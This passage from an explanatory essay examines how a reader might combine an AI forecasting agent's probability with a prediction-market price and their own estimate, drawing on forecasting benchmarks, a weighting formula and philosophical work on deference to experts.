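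Dominus also misdescribes the result by saying that the 442 entries lost to the price they had been shown. The test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, whereas ForecastBench had shown entrants a price from ten days earlier. The newer price was somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one, so the test was slightly harder than Dominus's description suggests. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than someone who simply copied it.

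AI can have caught up with superforecasters even though no entry demonstrably beats the market price. Two forecasters can be equally accurate without either being clearly better than the market, and the superforecasters don't pass the adjusted test either. Most of the 442 losing entries rank far below the top, and nobody claims that they match superforecasters. Half of ForecastBench's overall score also comes from dataset questions, which have no market price, so a system can lose to the price on the market questions and still match the superforecasters overall by doing well on the dataset questions.

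#### What happens when a model sees the price

ForecastBench's organisers ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in the instructions. Dominus compared the results:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| Models without the price | 51.5 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |

Without the market price, these models were barely more accurate than a coin flip. With it they were far more accurate, but still less accurate than the price itself, so on average their adjustments to the price made it worse. These are basic models rather than full agents with search tools, so the results without the price probably make agents look less accurate than they are.

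If an agent starts from the market price, its forecast will look accurate, but most of that accuracy comes from the market. This matters to anyone who uses an agent as a second opinion. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one of the top 30 entries on ForecastBench were within half a percentage point of the market price.

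An agent's forecast can closely match the market price without being copied from it. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would end up near the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that the current 36% seemed about right. Some agents, however, do give the source of their numbers. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. In its rationale for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

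An agent like that would be less useful to the metro reader than its record suggests. If it forecasts 61% when the price is 60 cents, it may have no evidence of its own, while a forecast of 75% would at least show that it didn't just copy the price.

### When models do better than the price

Market prices aren't equally accurate at all times. A new market may have had only a few trades, while one that is about to close has had months of news and argument. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested whether language models do better when the market is new. Ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets on politics, sports, the economy, science and technology, and finance, at five points in each market's life. The models could search for news published before the forecast date, but they couldn't see the price.

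The researchers report a skill score, which is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's. A score of +0.10 means that the model's Brier score was 10% lower than the market's, and −0.10 means that it was 10% higher. These are the results for three of the best-known models:

| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
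| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but none did from the halfway point on. None beat it over all five time points combined.

The models also did best when the market price was close to even. Seven of the ten beat the market at prices between 40 and 60 cents, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of +0.301. At prices below 10 or above 90 cents, all ten did much worse than the market. This is partly because the skill score measures a model's error relative to the market's, so a small difference looks large when the market's error is small. If an event has a 95% chance, a price of 95 cents has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and a forecast of 85% has one of 0.0575. The difference is only 0.01, but it gives the forecast a skill score of −0.21.

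Lee and colleagues also looked at the 303 cases in which Claude's forecast was more than 20 points away from the price. Claude was right to disagree in 81% of the cases where the price was between 40 and 60 cents, but in only 20% of those where it was below 10 or above 90 cents.

This is among the most useful evidence for judging a single disagreement, but there isn't much of it. The 81% comes from 68 forecasts, some of which may concern the same market at different times. The researchers give no confidence intervals and don't present the pattern as a trading rule. Half of the markets had traded less than about 35,000 dollars, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

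Accuracy also varied by subject. Claude beat the market on sports and the economy, but all ten models did worse than the market on politics and finance. Searching the web helped every model on average, but not on every subject. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search and did far worse with search.

The models' mistakes overlapped only partly with the market's, so combining a model's forecast with the market price could improve on the price alone, even if the model is less accurate than the market.

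### Models without search

Other researchers have tested language models without search tools, which shows how much of an agent's skill depends on research. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 models questions from Manifold, the play-money site. To be fair to the models, Douven compared each one with the market price on the date that model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

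Some of the models still had an unfair advantage because their training data included news of how older questions turned out. Douven therefore also looked at 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training had ended. The average of the 15 models scored 0.313 on these, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second on the original questions to ninth on the new ones.

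Developers who report that an AI system matches the best human forecasters have often tested it on questions that had already resolved, and the answers can leak in through the training data or the search results. Metaculus doesn't consider such tests conclusive, and it suspects that several past announcements resulted from leaks or statistical noise. Tests on questions that are still open, such as Metaculus's own tournaments and ForecastBench, avoid these leaks.

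In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, without search or any other information. They used a lower standard than the market price, which was to give the same forecast every time, equal to how often questions of this kind resolve YES. This would have scored 0.216 on the more recent questions (lower is better). The four Claude models did slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Newer Claude versions were no more accurate than older ones.

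A chatbot that answers from memory forecasts much less accurately than the same model with access to the news. When the developers of an agent called AIA Forecaster removed its search tool in a live test, its Brier score (lower is better) became 3.6 times as high, according to Metaculus. Most people who consult an agent will be using something better than a chatbot that answers from memory.

None of these three studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in *TimeSeek* are from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the newest in Douven's study are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Newer models would probably do better, given how quickly the bots have gained on the Pros. But market prices may also become more accurate, since traders can use the new models too.

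### Profit is a different test

An agent that makes money in a market isn't necessarily forecasting well, because profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026, *Foresight Arena*).

Suppose the metro line really has a 70% chance of opening on time, and YES costs 60 cents. An agent that puts the chance at 95% has a worse forecast than the market, because it is off by 25 points and the market by only 10. But it still makes an average of 10 cents per contract, before fees, by buying YES. The agent only has to be on the right side of the price to make money, while its Brier score also depends on how far it overshoots.

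An agent can also be more accurate than the market and still be unable to profit. If the true chance is 62%, an agent that forecasts 62% is exactly right and the market is 2 points off. But trading on that difference would cost the agent more than 2 cents per contract in fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

The agents' returns vary widely. The six models in *Prediction Arena* lost between 16% and 30.8% of their money on Kalshi, but losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. Forecasting skill alone is unlikely to explain such a difference between exchanges. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute it to other factors that affect profit.

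Some developers have done much better. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. A developer of Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

The second result is impressive, but people hear about results like this because they are extreme. Turning 35 dollars into 1.94 million takes almost sixteen doublings, which is hardly possible without large bets. Many other traders who bet that aggressively will have gone broke without making the news. The steadier 6% may be more typical of a good agent, though three months is a short time. Neither figure measures how accurate the agent's forecasts were on questions it chose not to bet on.

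#### How long a record has to be

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose measuring an agent's advantage as the market's Brier score minus the agent's on the same questions. An agent that copies the price gets zero, and unlike profit, the measure doesn't reward large or lucky bets. They calculate that an agent with an average advantage of 0.02 needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of that advantage being detected by a standard statistical test. An agent with an average advantage of 0.01 needs about 1,400.

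An advantage of 0.02 is large, because the market would have to be off by about 14 points on every question while the agent was exactly right. Few agents have a record long enough to establish even an advantage of that size. The spring match between bots and Pros had 99 questions. The live test of AIA Forecaster against market prices had 64, which its developers said was too few to tell which was more accurate. Twenty good calls on an agent's profile page are therefore very weak evidence of skill.

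### One agent, one question

In the metro example, the agent forecasts 75%, the price is 60 cents and the reader's own estimate is 45%. What can the reader infer from these averages about the agent's 75%?

The top-ranked AI agents come from specialised developers and do a lot of research on each question. General models with simple instructions do less well. Metaculus enters dozens of these simpler bots, and in spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, one such bot came 33rd out of 1,130, which is in the top 3%, but it was in the lower half of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised ones.

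If the reader knows nothing about the agent, the price of 60% is a safer forecast than the agent's 75%, since most of the AI systems on ForecastBench were less accurate than the price. If the agent is one of the few with a long record of beating the price, the case for 60% is much weaker. The price is also near the middle of the range, where the models in *TimeSeek* did best, and this favours the agent's forecast. If YES had cost 95 cents and the agent had forecast 75%, the reader would have good reason to suspect the agent had misread something, perhaps the settlement rules.

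An AI agent's record on a particular subject is of limited use, even if the reader can find one, because developers replace their models every few months and the record may belong to a model the agent no longer uses. Li and colleagues found that on the same 34 questions about geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score of the six models (0.102) and the newer Opus 4.6 had the worst (0.229), though with so few questions, much of that difference may be luck.

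A very good average still leaves a lot of room for error on one question. In the spring tournament the Pro team beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the overall result was almost a draw because many of the bots' wins were larger. If the agent's 75% is exactly right, there is still a 25% chance that the line opens late and the market's 60% looks better. If the market's 60% is exactly right, the agent has a 60% chance of looking better. An on-time opening is only 1.25 times as likely if the agent is right as if the market is right, so the reader will learn very little about the agent from this one result.

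AI agents have been ahead of the general public for some time. By October 2025 the median member of the public had fallen to 22nd place on ForecastBench, behind many language models. So if the reader's own 45% is based only on news the agent has also seen, the agent's forecast is probably more accurate. But these tests compare people and machines over hundreds of questions, most of which the people had no special reason to know about. They don't show whether an agent is more accurate about a metro line than someone who walks past the station every morning.

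## How much weight an agent's forecast deserves

A simple argument for full deference is that the metro reader should drop 45% and adopt the agent's 75% if they accept that the agent is the more accurate forecaster. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued this way about authorities in general, in a passage quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018).

Raz imagines someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do. This person gives the authority's verdict extra weight but sometimes still overrules it. They make mistakes at the authority's rate when they side with it and at their own, higher rate when they overrule it, so they would do better never to overrule it.

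For yes-or-no verdicts this is correct, as long as the person has no other evidence. Lackey describes experiments in which subjects guess the next colour of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always guess green and are right 75% of the time. People guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

With probabilities, a forecaster can choose a number between their own forecast and the agent's. Suppose two events both happen. The person gave them 50% and 90%, and the agent gave them 90% and 60%. The person's Brier score is 0.13 and the agent's is 0.085, so the agent did better. But the plain average of their forecasts, 70% and 75%, scores 0.076, which beats both. The average does well because the agent's larger error was on the event that the person forecast well.

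### The best weight

How far a reader should move toward an agent's forecast depends on what happened when they disagreed in the past. For example, the reader might have said 45% and the agent 75% on each of 40 earlier questions. If 30 of the events happened (75%), the reader should have adopted the agent's forecast. If 27 happened, the best forecast was 67.5%, three quarters of the way to the agent's. If 36 happened, it was 90%, which is higher than the agent's forecast. If only 18 happened, the reader should have stayed at 45%.

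Real disagreements vary in size, so we need a formula that pools them. Write *g* for the person's forecast, *f* for the agent's and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The errors are *e_g* = *g* − *y* and *e_f* = *f* − *y*. A forecast that gives the agent weight *w* is *g* + *w*(*f* − *g*), and its error is *e_g* + *w*(*f* − *g*). With E[ ] for the average over many questions, its Brier score is

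E[*e_g*²] + 2*w* E[*e_g*(*f* − *g*)] + *w*² E[(*f* − *g*)²]

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Since *f* − *g* is the same as *e_f* − *e_g*, the bottom of the curve is at

*w* = (E[*e_g*²] − E[*e_g* *e_f*]) / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

The numerator is the person's Brier score minus the average product of the person's and the agent's errors. The denominator is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, which equals the sum of the two Brier scores minus twice that average product.

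The average product of the two forecasters' errors measures how much their mistakes overlap. It is usually high because chance affects both errors in the same way. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, every sensible forecast was too high.

Suppose the person's Brier score is 0.10 and the agent's is 0.08. The best weight still depends on the overlap:

| Average product of errors | Best weight on the agent | Brier score with the best weight | Brier score with a weight of one half | Metro estimate with the best weight |
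|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.0733 | 0.0750 | 65% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.0775 | 0.0800 | 67.5% |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.0800 | 0.0850 | 75% |
| 0.085 | 1.5 | 0.0775 | 0.0875 | 90% |

At 0.07, for example, the weight is (0.10 − 0.07) / (0.10 + 0.08 − 0.14) = 0.75.

Full deference, a weight of 1, is best only when the average product of the person's and the agent's errors equals the agent's own Brier score, E[*e_g* *e_f*] = E[*e_f*²]. This means the agent's errors must be unrelated to the direction in which it disagrees with the person. If the agent tends to be too high when it is above the person and too low when it is below, it deserves a weight below 1. If it tends to move from the person's forecast towards the truth but not far enough, it deserves more than 1.

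An agent meets this condition if it is calibrated and already accounts for everything the person's forecast is based on. Calibration alone is not enough, since an agent can be calibrated while giving every contract the same forecast.

A weight above 1 can make sense because language models' forecasts are often too cautious. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that models hedge towards 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. They correct for this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns 75% into 87%. If the metro agent's developers have made no such correction, its 75% may understate the evidence it found. But many of the best bots already correct for past miscalibration, so the reader can't assume that this forecast is uncorrected.

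The formula also gives a rule for people who know only the two Brier scores. However much the errors overlap, the best weight on the agent's forecast is one half if the scores are equal and more than one half if the agent's score is better.

So the simple argument for deference fails, but full deference is often almost as accurate as the best mix of the two forecasts. When the product of their errors averages 0.07, full deference scores 0.08, the best mix scores 0.0775, and ignoring the agent scores 0.10. Someone who has good evidence that an agent is more accurate, but no idea how much its errors overlap with their own, could reasonably just adopt its forecast.

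Measuring the overlap takes a long record. In the example with 40 past questions, a difference of three events changes the best weight by 0.25, and luck alone can move the total by about three events. Few people have recorded even 40 forecasts on questions that an agent also answered.

### Weaker models can improve stronger forecasts

The formula can also give weight to an agent that is clearly less accurate. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this by asking whether language models could improve an existing forecast, such as a market price, which takes the place of the person's *g* in the formula.

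The researchers used 4,974 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. Of these, 2,941 came from Polymarket and Manifold with market prices, and 1,513 came with crowd forecasts. The other 520 were about things like economic statistics and share prices, and the researchers used standard statistical models to forecast them. Four open-weight language models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, answered every question without searching the web or seeing these prices or forecasts.

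The researchers combined the five forecasts question by question, in date order. For each question, they found the weights that would have worked best on earlier questions, using only those whose outcomes were known by then. They calculated one set of weights across all sources and another for the current question's source, then blended the two. The two sets counted equally for a source with 50 resolved questions, and the source's own weights counted more if it had a longer history. Finally, the researchers corrected the combined forecast for past miscalibration.

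| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Best combination of models only | 0.0873 |
| Existing forecast, corrected for miscalibration | 0.0757 |
| Existing forecast combined with the models | 0.0732 |

The best model scored 24.94% worse than the existing forecast, but adding the models to that forecast improved its score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The gain was about 0.0025, the same as removing an error of 5 percentage points from every question. Four methods that combined the forecasts more flexibly showed no more improvement than chance could explain.

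The gain was 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on the crowd platform INFER, but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the confidence interval included zero.

Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the markets and crowds within each source by participation, using trading volume and the number of traders or forecasters. In the bottom quarter, the models' combined weight averaged 0.202. It fell to 0.149 and 0.083 in the middle quarters and to 0.029 in the top quarter. If the price is 60% and the models' forecast is 75%, a weight of 0.202 gives a combined forecast of 63.0%, while 0.029 gives 60.4%. The weight probably falls because a busy market already reflects most of the information in the models' forecasts, but the comparison can't prove this, since busy markets also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

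#### What the model has already seen

In a second experiment, the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own. Their average Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but the maximum gain from combining their forecasts with the existing one fell by 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Their forecasts had moved closer to the existing one, with the average gap shrinking from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points.

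A reader who wants a second opinion should therefore prefer an agent that forecasts without seeing the market price, even if it scores a little worse.

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't help much either. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether confidence could predict when a model would beat the existing forecast. Using pairs of one win and one loss, they counted how often a signal was higher for the win, so a useless signal would score 50%. The models' stated confidence scored between 46% and 50%, while a signal based on their past performance against the existing forecast scored 68%.

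#### How far the result carries

These models were weak by the standards of late 2026, and they had no search tools. A modern agent should add more if it finds news the market has missed, but it may add nothing in a busy market if it mostly rereads what traders have already read.

The models also made their forecasts after the events. The researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training data was supposed to end, but they can't rule out that the models had already seen some of the answers. They kept back 1,173 newer questions for a final check, on which the gain was 0.0023, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. This gain is close in size to the main result and so mildly supports it, but the interval is also compatible with no gain.

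### Combining a stronger system with the price

AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, is much closer to a modern agent. Ten copies of a language model search for news and forecast independently. Another copy looks for points they disagree on, runs further searches to settle them, and changes the average forecast only if it is highly confident. A final step then pushes the forecast away from 50%.

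Alur and colleagues estimated the best weights for combining the system's forecast with the market price on two sets of questions. One contained the market questions from an early version of ForecastBench. The other covered 322 markets on politics, the economy and technology, with at least 5,000 contracts traded in each and forecasts on five dates.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Actively traded markets |
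|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 76 | 1,610 |
| System's Brier score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Market price's Brier score | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Combination's Brier score | 0.079 | 0.106 |
| Weight on the system (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |

In the actively traded markets, the system's forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. This matches Tiwari and colleagues' main finding, here with a much better forecaster. It also shows that the market's greater accuracy is not a good reason to ignore the agent, just as an agent's greater accuracy is not a good reason to ignore your own judgement.

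On the ForecastBench questions, combining the system's forecast with the market price did worse than using the system alone. Giving the system a weight of 1 would have matched its accuracy, but the researchers scored each question with a weight estimated from the other questions, and 75 questions are too few to estimate it well. Errors in the estimated weight reduced accuracy by more than the price could improve it.

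Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing on these questions, but the system's forecast may have already used the price, which would leave little for it to add. The system's score of 0.075 matches the one they report for the version that could see the price, while the version without it scored 0.085.

In the metro line example, the market price is 60% and the agent's forecast is 75%. Giving the agent a weight of 0.33 produces an estimate of 65%, and a weight of 0.87 produces 73%. The 0.33 weight is safer if the market is busy and the agent is of similar quality. A reader whose own forecast is 45% has three forecasts to combine, and should lower the estimate to the extent that the 45% rests on something the agent and the traders have missed.

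### Treating the agent as an expert

Philosophers have studied the same choice as a question about rational belief. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster to whom he defers completely. If her probability of rain is 60%, so is his. In general, to treat an adviser as an expert about an event *H* is to follow the rule

P(*H*, given that the adviser's probability is *x*) = *x*

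Elga adapts the term "expert" from the logician Haim Gaifman, whose *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* first appeared in 1986. Someone who treats the metro agent as an expert adopts its forecast of 75%, and would have adopted 20% or 95% if the agent had forecast that instead.

Deferring in this way means trusting the adviser's information as well as their judgement. Elga separates these with an example. Suppose he has secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should not adopt her 5%. He should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a "guru". If *X* is the extra information, the rule becomes

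P(*H*, given the adviser's probabilities) = the adviser's probability of *H* given *X*

This usually takes guesswork with a human forecaster, but if an AI agent answers questions, the reader can often give it the missing fact and ask for a new forecast. The request is better without the 45%, since Tiwari and colleagues' models drifted towards any forecast they were shown.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. If his forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. People can also misjudge who is a good adviser, so they should keep some doubt even about a perfect one. For the metro reader, 75% is an ordinary forecast, but a forecast of 0.1% while test trains were running would suggest that the agent had read about a different line.

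#### Two experts at once

*No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* proves that no consistent set of probabilities lets someone treat both the agent and the market as experts and average their forecasts when they differ. Roughly, suppose the right forecast is 60% when only the market price of 60% is known, 75% when only the agent's forecast of 75% is known, and a fixed average of the two when both are known. The average can be right only if, given any forecast from either source, the other's forecast equals it on average, which is possible only if the two never differ.

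Two good forecasts can be based on different evidence, and that evidence adds up. Suppose the chance of an on-time opening was 50% before anyone looked into it. Traders then find evidence that moves them to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the agent finds entirely separate evidence that moves it to 75%, or 3 to 1. Someone who has all the evidence should multiply the odds, which gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%, higher than either forecast.

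In practice the agent and the traders have usually read much of the same news, and the agent may have started from the price, so 82% would be far too high. But the example shows that another kind of rule may do better than the weight formula, which only finds the best forecast of the form *g* + *w*(*f* − *g*) with one weight for all questions.

### When the agent is an equal

If the reader thinks they and the agent are equally good at questions like this, philosophers would call the agent an epistemic peer. Elga argues that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own.

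His argument uses a horse race. Two friends who are equally good at judging close finishes watch the same race, and each is confident that a different horse won. Suppose it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% sure of being right, just because the judgement is their own. After many such disagreements, that friend could conclude, without learning any of the results, that they had been right about 70% of the time and were the better judge. But disagreeing with someone is no evidence of being better than they are.

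The same holds for the metro reader, who can't treat the agent as less reliable for saying 75% when the only reason to think that is too high is the reader's own forecast of 45%. If the two readings of the evidence are equally likely to be right, the estimate is 60%, halfway between them.

Elga's rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself. Under the rule, people who disagree with an adviser should weight their own view by how likely they would have thought they were to be right in such a disagreement, before considering the question. If the reader would have expected the agent to be right two times out of three, the agent's 75% and the reader's 45% combine to give ⅔ × 75% + ⅓ × 45% = 65%.

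How much weight a forecast deserves also depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. In an example that Elga takes from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one says 28 dollars each while the other says 280. The friend who said 28 can reasonably stay confident, because someone who gets an absurd answer has usually made a mistake. If a metro agent's rationale names the wrong station, the reader has a similar reason to discount its forecast.

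Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, discusses two meteorologists who have studied the same data and have equally good Brier scores. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen argues that each should move towards the other, because each has as much reason to trust the other's judgement as their own. The weight formula supports this, since it gives equally accurate forecasters a weight of one half each.

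The metro reader and the agent are probably not peers in this strict sense, because they have different evidence. Christensen doesn't think people should revise their beliefs when the person who disagrees simply lacks information they have. In his example, a friend thinks Christensen may have had cereal for breakfast, but Christensen clearly remembers having bacon and eggs.

#### The case for standing firm

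Kelly's *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) argues that people who have examined the evidence thoroughly need not compromise just because a peer disagrees, since the disagreement alone doesn't make their conclusion less reasonable. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. On this view, if the evidence supports 45%, a reader who saw this may stay at 45%, and the agent should move. If the evidence supports 75%, the reader should move all the way to 75%, because the evidence supported that forecast from the start.

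This is a coherent account of who has reasoned well, but it is poor advice for a forecaster. The reader already thinks the evidence supports 45%, and would be just as sure if it didn't. Because the rule works only for people who have made no mistake, it can't help the reader find out whether they have made one. Kelly later took a middle position, the total evidence view, which counts both the original evidence and the peer's opinion. That would put the reader between 45% and 75%, depending on how strong the original evidence is.

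A better reason to resist equal weight in some disputes is that the other party seems to have been wrong about related questions. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion. Forecasters can judge an agent this way with firmer evidence, because their questions get answered. If the agent wrongly predicted when the tunnels would be finished and when test runs would start, the reader has grounds to trust it less about the opening date.

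### Authority or adviser

Linda Zagzebski follows Raz's argument to its conclusion in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). She argues that if I judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, I should let that belief replace my own reasons rather than weigh it alongside them. She calls this preemption, and allows that a satellite navigation system, not only a person, can be an authority.

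A reader who accepts the metro agent as an authority therefore adopts 75%. The reader still remembers the reasons for 45% but no longer gives them any weight.

The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that belief, unlike the decision to sell a stock, has a third option, which is to suspend judgement. Someone who disagrees with an expert might do well to choose it. Zagzebski replies that the expert can also suspend judgement by saying that the evidence is inconclusive, so following the expert still gives the better record. This reply doesn't work for probabilities. The agent will forecast 67.5% only if its own evidence supports that figure, whereas the 67.5% in the table comes from combining its evidence with the reader's.

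*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) makes the related objection that preemption goes wrong when both sides already lean the same way. Suppose the reader and the agent both start at 50% and, using entirely separate evidence, each reach 75%. Multiplying the odds gives 90%, but preemption leaves the reader at 75%, which ignores the reader's own evidence.

Lackey rejects preemption altogether. One of her objections is that it gives people no way to notice an outrageous claim. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and says the patient could then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can see the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what they already know, which is the weighing that preemption is supposed to rule out.

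Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. A reader who regards both the market and the agent as authorities, and gets 60% from one and 75% from the other, has to go back to weighing them. People who stop gathering their own evidence have nothing else to rely on if they later lose faith in the authority.

Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else. She compares them to expert witnesses, who inform a jury but don't decide the case. Advisers must also be able to explain their advice. On this view, the metro reader should ask what the agent's 75% is based on. If it is based on the safety inspection, which the reader already knew about, they have less reason to move toward 75% than if the agent has found a signed contract with the train drivers. If the agent can't give reasons, its record still counts,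 but the reader can't tell which of their own reasons the forecast already takes into account.

Her most direct reply to Raz is that "always follow the authority" is not the best policy, even for yes-or-no verdicts. People would do better to follow it except when it is very probably wrong, provided they can recognise those exceptions. Suppose a person and an agent disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the agent is right on 80 of them. The person overrules it on the ten where they feel surest. Their total rises from 80 to 84 if they are right on seven of the ten, but falls to 76 if they are right on only three. The metro reader might reasonably make an exception after seeing that the station has no tracks, but not because of a general feeling that big projects run late, which the agent has almost certainly considered.

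## How people combine their own knowledge with a machine's forecast

Someone who has seen that a metro station has no tracks has good reason to overrule a forecast about the metro from an agent that has only read the news. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to estimate a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Even if the formula has an excellent record, nobody would stick with 90%, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

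The doctor has private information, which is anything with predictive value that a person knows and the machine's forecast leaves out. It needn't be secret. A story in yesterday's local paper counts if the agent hasn't read it.

In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed comparisons between clinicians and formulas. They concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, so their harmful changes outnumber their helpful ones.

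### What a private fact is worth

Suppose an agent gives a 40% chance that a company will announce a new factory in a certain town this year. Someone who lives there has seen surveyors measuring an empty field. If the company is going to announce the factory, the chance of surveyors turning up by now is perhaps 60%. If it isn't, they might still come for some other reason, say with a chance of 20%. The sighting is therefore three times as likely if the event will happen, and the resident can update the agent's forecast with Bayes' rule:

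final odds = agent's odds × (chance of the evidence if the event happens / chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

A forecast of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. Evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't multiplies those odds by three, giving 2 to 1, or 67%. Evidence one and a half times as likely would raise the forecast to 50%, and evidence ten times as likely would raise it to 87%.

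Now suppose the resident had written down 55% before looking at the agent's forecast. No weighted average of 40% and 55% comes to 67%. Seeing the surveyors tripled the resident's odds, so without the sighting the resident would have said 29% (odds of 55 to 45, divided by three). The agent's forecast is 40% and draws on more research, so the resident should replace the 29% with 40% and then triple the odds to account for the surveyors, which gives 67%. Averaging the two forecasts gives too little weight to the sighting, the only information the resident has that the agent lacks.

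This assumes that the sighting is separate from the agent's evidence. If the agent had already seen a photograph of the surveyors in the local paper, its 40% forecast would account for them and no adjustment would be needed. Moving to 67% would then be an error of 27 percentage points, as large as the error of staying at 40% if the agent had not known about them.

If the resident doesn't know whether the agent missed the sighting, the best estimate is the average of 67% and 40%, weighted by the chance that it did. If that chance is one half, the estimate is 53%. Asking the agent, where possible, is better than guessing.

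*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask people how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information they have and it lacks, instead of asking them for a forecast of their own. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking for an adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. In the factory example, the resident's 55% includes a rough guess about everything the agent has already researched, along with the errors in that guess. An answer like "raise it, because of the surveyors" avoids those errors because it covers only what the resident can add.

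### When overrides helped in the field

The best field evidence comes from companies that forecast sales of each of their products, rather than from prediction markets. Software produces a first forecast, and planners then adjust it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual software as a simple statistical method that extends each product's own past sales into the future. The planners are supposed to add market intelligence about exceptional circumstances, such as a coming promotion.

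*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the published version of that research, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the companies' actual sales. The planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

A likely explanation is that planners make large changes when they have a specific reason, such as a supermarket chain cancelling its order. They may make small changes only because the number looks slightly wrong and they feel they ought to do something. Small changes to probabilities are mostly a waste of time. Moving an agent's forecast from 75% to 72% when 75% was right worsens the average Brier score by only 0.0009.

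Fildes and colleagues also found that upward changes were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and were more often in the wrong direction. They attributed this to a general bias towards optimism. The equivalent in a prediction market would be a commuter who wants the new line and keeps finding reasons to raise the estimate of its chances.

Those forecasts came from simple software, but the asymmetry also appears with AI. In 2022 Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl studied a large retailer whose planners could change an AI system's forecasts. Large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate.

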